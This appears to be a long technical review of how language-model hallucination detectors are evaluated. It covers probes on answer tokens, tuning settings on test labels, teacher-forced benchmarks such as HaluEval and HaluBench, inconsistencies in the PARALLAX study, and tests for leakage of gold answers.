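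Luo and colleagues' baseline is a probe on the last exact answer token. For the base Llama-3-8B model, its AUROC was 0.776 on TriviaQA and 0.822 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Orgad and colleagues reported 0.82 and 0.81. The probe therefore works without the gold answer. It is harder to tell whether the gold answer inflated the earlier figures, because one new result is lower and the other slightly higher, and Luo and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples per dataset instead of 10,000. They also report no detection results for a last-token probe, so we can't tell how much of the advantage of exact answer tokens remains without the gold answer.

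No published study appears to have compared the two extraction methods on the same responses. The experiment would take few resources. Researchers would extract every answer both ways, train a probe on each set of positions, and compare both probes with a last-token probe.

### Probes that need no marked position

Some detectors avoid the extraction step by scoring every token. The probe in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) does this as the model writes. Its training data label the names and other entities in a response as supported or hallucinated. Part of the training objective rewards a high score on at least one token of a hallucinated entity and low scores on all the tokens of a supported one. In "born in 2002", for example, the probe can learn to give a high score only to the final digits.

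*DRIFT* (2026) describes a detector that uses all the answer tokens written so far. On multi-step exam questions, its AUROC was 4.9 points higher with the whole answer than with the first 5%. The gain from waiting is fairly small, which suits a system designed to stop bad answers early.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticize the habit of reading the last token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the words before "Latvia" don't yet make a claim that could be true or false, but the probes they examined gave confident predictions on words such as "the" and "of". They argue that the position of the relevant token isn't known in advance, so a probe should learn to find it.

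Their method, sAwMIL, treats a statement as a bag of tokens with a single label. For the probe that recognizes true statements, a positive label means that at least one token in the bag carries the signal. The method first fits a classifier to the bags and finds the highest-scoring tokens in the positive ones. It labels these tokens positive and all others negative, then trains a final classifier on individual tokens. A token can be labeled positive only if it belongs to the part of the statement that completes the claim, such as "Latvia". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad can mark that part because they built the statements themselves. Training therefore uses some knowledge of where that part is, but the trained probe is applied to all the tokens.

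Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found the answer's position as a by-product of training a text encoder to judge whether two answers to a question state the same fact. They trained it on whole answers with no tokens marked. In 167 of 232 correct responses (72%), the token the encoder weighted most was inside the gold answer, compared with 3.9% for a random token. They needed the gold answer only to check this. However, they checked only correct responses, and a detector also has to find the key words in wrong ones.

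Some positions can also be supplied only by an annotator. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) compares the first token of a hallucinated passage with the tokens that follow it, using scores such as those computed from logits. This comparison is an offline diagnostic; a detector that read only the first hallucinated token would need someone to have already found the hallucination.

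### Choosing among 30 answers

Orgad and colleagues also used their probe to choose between answers. They sampled 30 responses to each question and picked the one to which the probe gave the highest probability of being correct. They then sorted the questions by how often the model had been right. These are the accuracies for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA:

| Questions | Default answer | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
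|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Model mostly right | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Right and wrong answers about equally common | 32% | 50% | 78% |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time, but right at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |

The probe makes the largest difference in the last row. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once, and the probe picked Blaenavon, the correct answer. But assigning a question to one of the last three rows requires the gold answer, so a running system can't reserve the probe for the questions where it helps. On questions the model mostly gets right, using the probe instead of the most frequent answer would lose ten points.

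Only the first row describes what a user would get. The gain over the most frequent answer is four points in that row and 13 points on Math (70% against 57%). For the base Mistral model on TriviaQA, the probe's choice was right 62% of the time, slightly less often than the default answer. Orgad and colleagues present the experiment as a diagnostic rather than a way to correct errors.

They also trained probes to recognize the type of question from the model's internals, which would remove the need for the gold answer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probes' AUROC was 0.84 for questions that drew many different answers but 0.67 for questions to which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. These confident errors are therefore among the hardest to recognize, although they are where a warning would be most useful.

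### Tuning on the test labels

Most scores have settings that apply to every output, such as the layer, the attention head or the weight given to one of several signals. Write θ for the settings. Developers usually choose

θ* = the θ with the highest AUROC on D

where D is a set of labeled cases. The choice of D doesn't make the score answer-dependent, but it matters for the reported result. If D is separate from the test set, the test AUROC is a fair estimate for new cases of the same kind. If D is the test set, θ* partly reflects the accidents of those particular cases, and the AUROC is likely to be too high.

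Many studies keep the data used for tuning separate from the test data. Orgad and colleagues chose the layer for each token on validation data, and Luo and colleagues did the same for their detectors. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) sets aside 1,000 labeled items for choosing a cutoff, separate from the 1,800 test items. Automatic searches need the same separation. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses Bayesian optimization, which tries the most promising settings first, to choose a probe's layer. Such a search would be fair if it used validation labels rather than test labels.

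To see the size of the problem, suppose that a score is useless, so that its true AUROC is 0.5, and that the test set has m bad and n good answers. The measured AUROC will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

σ = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

With 100 bad and 100 good answers, the AUROC of a useless configuration has a standard deviation of √(201/120,000), or 0.041. If a developer tries 100 such configurations with independent results and reports the best, the expected AUROC is 0.5 + 2.51 × 0.041 = 0.60, because the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. On a fresh test set, the same configuration would score about 0.50.

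| Useless configurations tried | Expected best AUROC, 100 bad and 100 good | Expected best AUROC, 1,000 bad and 1,000 good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads to choose from, so a thousand configurations is not an extreme number. But the table exaggerates the usual problem, because neighboring layers give similar results and 100 layers or heads amount to fewer than 100 independent tries. Larger test sets help more than shorter searches. With 1,000 answers of each kind, even the best of 1,000 useless configurations has an expected AUROC of 0.54.

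Moving the cutoff above which a system flags an answer doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers. It does change F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are bad) with recall (the share of bad answers that the system flags). If half the answers in a test set are bad, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Choosing the cutoff with the best F1 on that test set therefore guarantees even a useless score an F1 of at least 0.67, as long as one of the cutoffs tried flags everything.

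### A mixing weight and a similarity cutoff

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, report tuning a weight on their evaluation benchmarks. They study two kinds of hallucination. Extrinsic ones lack support in the model's training data, and intrinsic ones contradict the supplied context or go beyond it. Their detectors are variants of an existing method, RAUQ, which gives each token of a response a confidence

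c_t = α · p_t + (1 − α) · a_t · c_{t−1}

Here p_t is the token's probability, a_t is its attention to the previous token, and c_{t−1} is the previous token's confidence. The variants replace a_t with other averages of attention, such as the average over all input tokens. A response gets a high uncertainty score if its tokens have low confidence.

The weight α can change c_t a good deal. For a token with a probability of 0.8, an attention of 0.5 to the previous token and a previous confidence of 0.9, c_t is 0.73 with α = 0.8 but 0.52 with α = 0.2. Hajji and colleagues tried the nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the highest AUROC on HalluLens, SQuAD-v2 and FaithEval, the same benchmarks they used to report results for the two kinds of hallucination. The reported AUROCs therefore include some benefit from the tuning.

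They don't report how large this benefit is, but it matters more when RAUQ is compared with methods that have no α to tune. On all datasets combined, the best variant beat the original RAUQ by between 0.004 and 0.011 on five of six models and lost by 0.002 on the sixth. That comparison is roughly even because both had a tuned α, although the best variant was picked from four after the results were known. Its lead over the strongest of the methods without an α, which include semantic entropy, was as small as 0.003 on one model, and tuning alone could account for that.

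Tuning the weight α is unlikely to account for the results on passages that contradict themselves. On those passages, the best RAUQ variants had an AUROC of 0.72 for the model Qwen-2.5-7B, and no method outside the RAUQ family exceeded 0.51. One of those methods, perplexity, is a standard measure of how improbable a text is to the model, and it had an AUROC of 0.50. If α were 1, the attention term would disappear and RAUQ would rank responses exactly as perplexity does. The gap between the two must therefore come from the attention term, and trying nine values of α could hardly produce a gap that large by chance.

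The evaluation also included CoQA, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, three question-answering datasets that were not used to choose α. Separate results for these datasets would have given a fairer estimate of how the tuned weight performs on new data, but Hajji and colleagues pooled them with the rest.

Hoche and colleagues took the opposite approach. They sample 20 answers to a question and place two in the same group if the encoder's similarity score exceeds a cutoff τ. The uncertainty is the entropy of the group sizes, which is high when the answers disagree. Unlike a cutoff for flagging, τ affects the AUROC, because it changes the groups and so the score itself. They fixed τ at 0.5 and then measured what other values would have given, averaged over 18 combinations of model and dataset:

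| Cutoff τ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.656 | 0.693 | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.751 |

They report 0.724 as their main result instead of 0.751, because choosing τ to get the higher score would have made the score depend on the evaluation data. They also kept their original training settings after finding others that scored 0.006 higher. For kernel language entropy, a competing method, they used the settings that gave it the best results, so any bias in that comparison is against their own method.

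The steady rise across the table doesn't look like chance. A developer who tuned τ on separate labeled data would probably also have picked a high value, and most of the gain might have carried over to new questions. An AUROC tuned on the test set can therefore reflect both a real improvement and a lucky fit, and telling them apart requires separate data.

### Moving to a new task

Even a setting chosen on separate data may fail on a different kind of question. Orgad and colleagues tested this by training a probe on one dataset and applying it to another, for all pairs of their ten datasets. The design gave the probes two advantages that a running system wouldn't have. For each target dataset, they chose the token and layer that worked best on that dataset, then trained probes at that location on the others. They also reported

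max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

so that a probe whose scores ran backward on the new dataset still counted as informative.

The reversal needs labels from the target dataset. A probe with an AUROC of 0.30 gives its highest scores mainly to good answers, and someone who knows this can turn it into a detector with an AUROC of 0.70. A bank that installed the probe without labeled cases of its own would tend to send wrong answers to customers and correct ones to reviewers. On the dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the formula would raise the AUROC of one untrained score, the mean probability of the base Mistral model's exact answer tokens, from 0.02 to 0.98.

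Despite these advantages, the probes transferred poorly. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely did better than the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, a score that needs no training. The AUROCs are therefore weak evidence of a general signal of truth inside the model. Orgad and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overstated how well probes generalize. Their design favored transfer, so correcting it would strengthen this conclusion.

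Probes did sometimes transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the questions about film roles, which all test factual recall. Orgad and colleagues therefore recommend probes mainly for detecting errors in a specific task. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested common probes on 16 models and reached a similar view. They found no reliable direction for truth that carried over between settings, and in some settings the probes did worse than asking the model.

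Tools trained on gold answers can still transfer well. Hoche and colleagues trained their encoder on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to one dataset, NQ-Open, and tested it with six other models and six other datasets. Using it in place of the original comparison or weighting step improved 120 of 126 results. The encoder's task is easier than a probe's, because it only has to detect whether two answers agree, not whether either is true. Its settings also stayed the same throughout, so the results didn't depend on labels from the new tasks.

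## Benchmarks that put the answer into the model's input

A probe reads a model's internals while the model processes text. In many benchmarks, that text includes an answer someone else wrote in advance. The probe can then score well by detecting a difference in wording between the benchmark's true and false answers, even if the model's own correct and incorrect answers don't differ in that way.

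### Teacher forcing step by step

In ordinary generation, a language model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token is added to the input for the next. Afterward, a person or a program compares the finished answer with the gold answer and labels it good or bad.

Teacher forcing replaces the model's choices with a prewritten answer. One question in the dataset HaluEval asks which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also known as Midland Trail. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the dataset's false answer is U.S. Highway 70. To test a detector on the false answer, an experimenter does the following:

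1. Add "U.S. Highway 70" to the end of the question.
2. Run the model once over the whole text. It still computes next-token probabilities at every position, but the program ignores the token it prefers.
3. Read the internal vectors at the answer's tokens, or the probabilities that the model gave those tokens.
4. Take the label, "bad", from the dataset.

The model might have answered "U.S. Highway 60" if it had generated its own answer. The label therefore describes the text rather than an error by the model. A probe trained on such cases may learn to recognize false statements but not the model's own mistakes.

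The forced run is harmless in itself. In a model that writes from left to right, the internals at each token depend only on the text up to that point, so feeding the model an answer it wrote earlier reproduces its original internals, apart from rounding. Problems can arise from who wrote the answer and where its label came from.

### One answer, two answers, or an altered answer

A detector can score a single prewritten answer without a label marking it as correct or incorrect. It receives only the question and the answer, as it would in use. A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers can learn any difference between the two groups, including falsehood, length, style and how likely the model is to generate the wording.

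Showing a correct and a false answer together requires the gold answer, so nobody can build that prompt for a question whose answer is unknown. If the prompt also marks which answer is correct, a probe can read the label. If it doesn't, the task becomes a two-way choice, which can still be hard. Having the gold answer in the input doesn't guarantee a better score. In *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT's accuracy on questions fell from 62.59% to 49.19% when it was given the true answer for contrast.

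When a program generates false answers from the correct ones, the detector doesn't need the gold answer, but the test may still be too easy because the false answers can share patterns that the program introduced. HaluEval gave ChatGPT each question's right answer and told it to write a false one that was at most about five words longer. Many right answers are only a word or two long, so five more words can multiply the length.

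*Chainpoll* measured the result. According to *Chainpoll* (2023), the false answers to HaluEval's questions average 66 characters and the true ones 14. About 90% of the true answers have fewer than 25 characters, but only 5% of the false ones do. A detector that flags every answer with 25 or more characters would thus catch 95% of the bad answers and wrongly flag 10% of the good ones. Its AUROC would be

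0.95 × 0.90 + ½ × (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.925

where the second term counts ties as half. This detector knows nothing about highways or about the model.

Newer datasets can have the same flaw. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings. The hallucinated answers average 76.5 words, compared with 35.0 for the faithful ones. The shortest hallucinated answer has 28 words and the median faithful answer has 25, so more than half of the faithful answers are shorter than every hallucinated one.

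Length can also be a legitimate signal, because a running system can measure it. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer even when models write them freely, and that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors. But HaluEval exaggerates the length difference, so a detector that relies on it will probably do worse on real answers than on the benchmark.

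### Twenty-two detectors on six datasets

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods across 12 models and six datasets, and concluded that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from how the benchmarks are built. They classify four datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions) as teacher-forced, with a correct and a hallucinated answer in the same prompt, and the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as live, meaning the model writes its own answers.

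Only Llama-3.3-70B was tested with all 22 methods. For the other 11 models, they ran three probes and one sampling method on two of the datasets. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | none | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
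| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The text-only control, TxtEmb, uses the words of the answers and none of the model's internals. DRIFT is the researchers' own probe, unrelated to the detector of the same name in the previous section. It averages the model's internal vectors over the answer's tokens at each of four layers, between 60% and 85% of the model's depth. It then subtracts each layer's average from every later one, and a logistic regression classifies the answer from the six differences and two measures of each difference's size. SAPLMA, a probe from 2023, uses only the last token's vector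 at one layer. The activation-variance probe measures how much the internals vary over ten sampled answers. All three probes train on labeled answers.

DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96, but the control's was 0.98. When Llama wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62. On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA both reached 0.91, and each averaged 0.879 across all 12 models. Most methods that train without labels stayed near 0.5. Hussain and Kantarcioglu infer that the control identifies scores based on surface text, and that HaluBench measures how well supervised probes actually perform.

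### What the datasets contain

That inference depends on which answers the models wrote themselves, and the papers that introduced the datasets tell a different story.

| Dataset | Good answers | Bad answers | Classified by Hussain and Kantarcioglu as |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (questions) | from an existing dataset | ChatGPT, shown the right answer | teacher-forced |
| MedHallu | from an existing dataset | Qwen2.5-14B, shown the right answer | teacher-forced |
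| TruthfulQA | reference answers | reference answers | teacher-forced in some places, live in others |
| HaluBench | mostly from existing datasets | mostly ChatGPT or GPT-4o, shown the right answer | live |
| RAGTruth | six older models, writing freely | the same six models | live |

In the standard **HaluEval** test by Li and colleagues, a model sees one answer, chosen at random from the true and the false one, and judges whether it contains a hallucination. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing platform, uses HaluEval the same way. The contrast test, which put both answers in the prompt and lowered ChatGPT's accuracy, was a side experiment. *CHORD* (2026) describes a third use, in which the model writes its own answer from the supplied passage and never sees the false one. HaluEval also includes 5,000 ChatGPT responses to ordinary requests. People checked these responses and found hallucinations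 in 977.

A diagram in *PARALLAX* shows a prompt with both answers, marked "Correct" and "Hallucination". Hussain and Kantarcioglu may have used this prompt in their own tests, but they also describe reading the model's internals over a prompt followed by a single response. If they did use it, the flaw is in their setup and doesn't extend to other studies that used HaluEval.

**MedHallu** (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also shows a detector one answer at a time. It uses 10,000 questions from PubMedQA, whose answers come from the abstracts of medical papers. Qwen2.5-14B wrote the false answers. *PARALLAX* wrongly attributes them to GPT-4, and its citation for MedHallu leads to *MedHallBench* (2024), a different benchmark. Each false answer had to be within 10% of the true one's length, which removes the length clue that makes HaluEval so easy and may be why the text-only control reached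 only 0.71.

True and false answers can still differ in style. One true answer in MedHallu begins "This is the first report of mitochondria and chloroplasts moving" and later uses the phrase "we have shown", as the conclusion of a paper would. The false answer just states how mitochondria regulate holes in a leaf. A probe could learn to recognize the style in which researchers report results.

The filtering in MedHallu has the opposite effect, making the test harder for detectors that resemble the models used to filter it. Pandit and colleagues showed three language models each false answer beside the true one, and preferred false answers that at least one model picked as more accurate. A dataset built from gold answers can therefore understate a detector's ability as well as overstate it.

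Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed TruthfulQA to test the answers that models generate to 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead used 1,634 cases taken from the reference answers, 817 good and 817 bad. They call the dataset teacher-forced in the main text but live in two appendices. The split is exactly even for all 12 models, which fits only prewritten answers.

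**HaluBench** consists mostly of prewritten answers as well. In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 of its roughly 14,900 items from HaluEval. Another 4,000 come from four question-answering datasets, half with the gold answer and half with a version that GPT-4o subtly changed to make it wrong. Only the 900 items from RAGTruth, about 6%, have answers that a model wrote freely. A random sample of 500 items, the number Hussain and Kantarcioglu used, would include about 335 from HaluEval and 30 from RAGTruth.

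So the 0.91 on HaluBench is largely a result on HaluEval's answers. This also explains an inconsistency in *PARALLAX*. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench but 0.507 on RAGTruth. *PARALLAX* attributes the first score to transfer "within the same regime", although it had put HaluEval and HaluBench in opposite regimes.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains natural errors. It collects 17,790 responses that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three Llama-2 models wrote from supplied documents. Two people checked each response and marked every passage that the documents contradicted or didn't support, even if it might be true. They agreed on 91.8% of responses.

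None of those six models is among the 12 in *PARALLAX*. The human labels apply only to the original responses, so a study that uses them must feed those responses to its own models. The RAGTruth and HaluBench tests were therefore teacher-forced too. One of the researchers' own methods supports this reading, because they say it works only with teacher forcing and they report results for it on both datasets. The method reads the model's internals just before and after a supplied answer.

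Comparing the teacher-forced datasets with the live ones therefore mainly compares artificial errors with natural ones. The 0.62 on HaluEval is the only result in *PARALLAX* for answers that the tested model clearly wrote itself.

### Figures that disagree

The text-only control has problems of its own. Its formula is

s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref))

where r_hal is the hallucinated answer, r_ref is the reference answer, and tfidf turns each into a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight. The cosine is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if the answers have no words in common. For the Zilpo Road question, the formula compares "U.S. Highway 70" with "U.S. Highway 60" and gives one number for the pair. Both answers then have the same score, and if this happens in every pair, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The reported 0.98 can't come from the formula as written.

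If the control instead compared the answer under test with the reference, every correct answer would score 1, because it is the reference, and nearly every false answer would score less. The AUROC would be about 1.0 on all the paired datasets, including TruthfulQA, where the reported figure is 0.69. Each HaluBench item contains only one answer, so the formula lacks one of its inputs there.

The paper doesn't explain how the control scored a single answer. One guess is that it used a classifier trained on the words of the answers, which would make the reported figures easier to explain. Such a classifier should do very well on HaluEval and less well on MedHallu, where the answers' lengths match. It would also be a fair control, because it could score a new answer without the gold one.

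The control's results also conflict. In the main table it scores 0.77 on HaluBench and has no result on RAGTruth, but a diagram shows it at about 0.50 on live datasets. In the same diagram, the control explains 81% of the variation in the methods' AUROCs on the teacher-forced datasets. The control has only one value per dataset, so it can explain only differences between datasets. Those differences make up about 5% of the variance across the main table's 88 results for the four teacher-forced datasets, so the 81% must come from a smaller selection of results.

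DRIFT's score on HaluEval is 0.96 in the main table, 0.910 in a table of checks and 0.640 in the table of transfer results. On MedHallu, the three scores are 0.55, 0.890 and 0.401. DRIFT scores 0.62 on live HaluEval answers, a drop of 0.34, 0.29 or 0.02 depending on which table's HaluEval score is used for comparison. The researchers don't explain how they labeled the live answers.

They also write that teacher forcing inflates AUROC by up to 0.43. The only matching figure is a gain of 0.431 on MedHallu, from 0.548 for the best single method to 0.979 for a combination of four methods. Both results use teacher forcing, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of teacher forcing.

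SAPLMA's results are also hard to reconcile. It scored 0.54 on HaluEval but 0.91 on HaluBench, which is mostly HaluEval. This may be because the HaluEval prompts contained both answers, while the HaluBench prompts contained only one.

On RAGTruth, the summary gives AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57 for all 22 methods, but the main table lists 0.78 for the activation-variance probe and 0.39 for PRISM. Sampling error can't easily explain the 0.78. The researchers used 500 RAGTruth responses and say they held out a fifth of each dataset for testing. With about 31 test responses in one class and 69 in the other, the AUROC of an uninformative score would have a standard deviation of 0.063, so 0.78 is more than four standard deviations above chance. The figure could still be a misprint, but if it is right, it contradicts the claim that no method beat chance on this dataset.

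### Conclusions that hold up

The warning about HaluEval still holds because its question-answering labels are easy to predict from the text of the answers. The answer lengths reported in *Chainpoll* establish this without any figures from *PARALLAX*. A high AUROC on those answers is therefore poor evidence that a method detects anything about the model's uncertainty. The same problem isn't established for MedHallu and TruthfulQA, where the study's text-only scores are moderate and it is unclear how the researchers computed them.

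The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is in the expected direction, but it comes from one probe, one model and one dataset. The live answers lack ChatGPT's habits, but their errors may also be subtler than those in the prewritten answers, so even a detector that ignored style could do worse on them.

Supervised probes did well on HaluBench for all 12 models, with DRIFT ranging from 0.774 to 0.915. This is good evidence that they can separate mostly gold answers from mostly machine-altered ones, but little evidence about whether they would catch a model's own errors.

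The poor results for methods without labels are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of those methods were designed for a different task. INSIDE measures how much a model's internals vary over several sampled answers to a question. If the benchmark supplies the answer to be judged, INSIDE gives the same score whether that answer is true or false, so its AUROC should be about 0.5. It was 0.50 on HaluEval, MedHallu and HaluBench, but 0.59 on TruthfulQA. Semantic entropy has the same limitation, and it did far better when Farquhar and colleagues used it on the model's own answers. A fair comparison would use labeled answers that each model wrote itself. Even on supplied answers, some methods without labels scored above chance, with MIND and two others reaching 0.67 on HaluBench.

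The near-chance results on RAGTruth are also somewhat suspect, because natural responses contain clues to their labels too. Niu and colleagues found hallucinations in 14% of GPT-4's responses and 66% of Mistral-7B's. Predicting hallucinations only from which of the six models wrote a response would give an AUROC of about 0.74 over the whole dataset, so a probe that learned just to recognize the model should score above 0.47. *PARALLAX* used 500 responses in total, which may have been too few to train its probes.

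*Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on the full training split of RAGTruth and concluded that a model's hidden states can reveal hallucinations even in responses that another model wrote. Leaving one writer model's responses out of training lowered AUROC by at most roughly 0.02, so the probes don't seem to depend on having seen that model's responses. However, the study relies largely on this one dataset, and the probes may have learned its annotators' conventions.

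RAGTruth is still a hard test. Ravi and colleagues asked language models to judge whether its responses were faithful, and GPT-4o was right 84.3% of the time. Only 160 of the 900 responses contained hallucinations, so calling every response faithful would have been right 82.2% of the time.

### Checking text that someone else wrote

Teacher forcing is the natural method when the text already exists. For example, a hospital may want to check a discharge summary written by a doctor or another company's model. It can feed the summary and the patient's records to its own model and examine that model's internals. The hospital wants to know whether the summary is right, so it doesn't matter whether its own model would have written it.

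Hallucination probes can work across models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* tested probes on text from models other than the one they were trained on, and their AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model results. This requires an extra forward pass, because the monitoring model has to process text that it didn't generate.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a detector that disturbs a model's internals and measures how the score of an answer changes. The main version compares the model's answer with an alternative supplied by the benchmark, which a running system wouldn't have. A stricter version feeds the model only its own answer, before and after the disturbance. Its AUROC averaged 0.856 for Mistral and 0.781 for Qwen. The alternative answer helped in most settings, but the detector works without it, and that version can be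 deployed.

Scoring the options of an exam question is another proper use, since the options are part of the input. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, add each option to the question in turn and read the model's internal vector at the last token. To find a direction that indicates correctness, they use 50 labeled questions and average

d = h(Q, correct answer) − average of h(Q, wrong answer)

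where h is the vector scaled to length 1. An option's score is its projection onto this direction, and the program picks the highest. The wrong answers in the formula are essential. When the researchers subtracted the vector for a question with no answer, the direction mostly captured the presence of an answer. For Gemma-2-2B on science questions, that version chose correctly 27.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the version with wrong answers and 44.4% for choosing the most probable option.

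On single question–answer pairs, the direction had a detection AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answer's log-probability. Scoring a new case doesn't require a gold answer, but the comparison doesn't rule out that the direction relies on clues in the wording, because log-probability isn't a text-only control. The directions for science questions and for TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular in two of three small models, and a direction fitted to science questions failed on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent several separate kinds of correctness. Differences in wording between the two datasets could produce the same pattern, and a classifier trained only on the text of the answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

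## Tests that expose the dependence, and how common it is

A researcher can test whether a metric needs the correct answer by corrupting the gold answers and checking whether the scores change. A classifier given only the text can't show this, though it can show that a benchmark's wording explains a high AUROC.

### Corrupting the gold answers

The test has four steps:

1. Save the answers to be scored and their labels, and keep both fixed.
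2. Run the whole scoring program from the raw data and save every feature.
3. Replace each gold answer in the data with the gold answer to a different question, and do the same with the gold evidence.
4. Run the program again, including any step that builds prompts, and compare the features.

A deployable metric doesn't change when the gold answer is replaced. In the earlier example, a model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.55 and "Canberra" 0.30. If "Ottawa" replaces "Canberra" as the gold answer, the model's own answer still has a probability of 0.55, but the probability of the "correct" answer drops from 0.30 to whatever the model gave Ottawa. Deleting the gold answers is a cruder test that often makes an answer-dependent program crash. Some programs give slightly different results on every run, so a second run with the original gold answers is a useful control.

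Any material that a running system would have must stay unchanged. In a multiple-choice test, this means corrupting the answer key but not the options. In a benchmark with prewritten answers, the answer being tested stays unchanged even if its text came from the gold field.

*The Detectability Gap* passes this test, with the difference of 0.0 mentioned earlier. Its main detector combines 36 features, such as how much three sampled answers agree. The program compares the first sentence of each answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues searched for the gold answer. Two of the study's models are diffusion models, which refine a whole answer over many steps, and the detector is meant to raise a warning before the last step. The researchers therefore also checked whether the features depended on later steps, which a running system wouldn't have yet. They overwrote everything after each of 31 checkpoints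 with noise, and the features at the checkpoint again changed by 0.0.

Passing doesn't make a detector accurate. On TriviaQA, this detector separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.97 when the model's wrong answers varied between samples, but only 0.71 when the model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

A metric can also pass the test even though it depends on the gold answer. GGA, the knowledge-graph detector, uses the gold answer to choose the facts in the prompt and the path it measures attention to. A tester who started from stored prompts and paths would see no change, because the original gold answers had already been used to choose them. The test also misses settings tuned on the test labels, since the tuned values stay the same when the gold answers change.

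### Shuffling the labels

Another common check is to label the answers "good" or "bad" at random and recompute the AUROC. If it stays well above 0.5, something is wrong with the experiment.

This check can't detect a score that contains the gold answer. In the four invented cases used earlier to work out an AUROC by hand, the dissimilarities to the gold answer were 0.60, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.00, and the AUROC was 1.0 because the first two were the bad answers. The six ways to label two of the four answers bad give AUROCs of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which average exactly 0.5, so the score passes even though it is computed from the gold answer. Shuffling moves the labels to other questions but leaves each gold answer with its own question, which breaks the link between labels and scores that produced the high AUROC.

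Averaged over all shuffles of the test labels, the AUROC of any fixed score is 0.5, because each answer in a pair is labeled bad equally often. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the labels 30 times for their highest AUROCs. One of their methods had an AUROC of 1.00 on both HaluEval and MedHallu, which they attribute to how the benchmarks were built. Its shuffled averages were 0.500 and 0.497, as expected for any fixed score. The spread of the shuffled AUROCs is more useful, because it shows how high a useless score might get by luck.

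Shuffling before training and tuning is a better test, because it can reveal whether test labels influenced the detector. In the earlier calculation with 200 test answers, the best of 100 useless configurations would still score about 0.60 after such a shuffle. Repeating the experiment with random numbers in place of the features is a similar test. In *The Detectability Gap*, detection fell to chance with shuffled labels and stayed within 0.06 of chance with random features. These results are evidence against label leakage, but only the corruption test rules out features that use the gold answer.

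### Comparing with the text alone

A baseline that sees only the text of an answer tests for inflation. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a logistic regression on six simple features of an answer:

- whether it starts with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how often it hedges, with words such as "probably"
- its number of words
- their average length
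- the share of different words

Each training split kept both answers to a question on the same side. The AUROC was 0.973 on HaluEval, 0.821 on MedHallu and 0.715 on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. Without the length features, the HaluEval figure fell to 0.544. On MedHallu, word count alone reached 0.710, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that a false answer's length must be within 10% of the true one's. These results fill a gap left by *PARALLAX*, whose text-only scores are hard to interpret.

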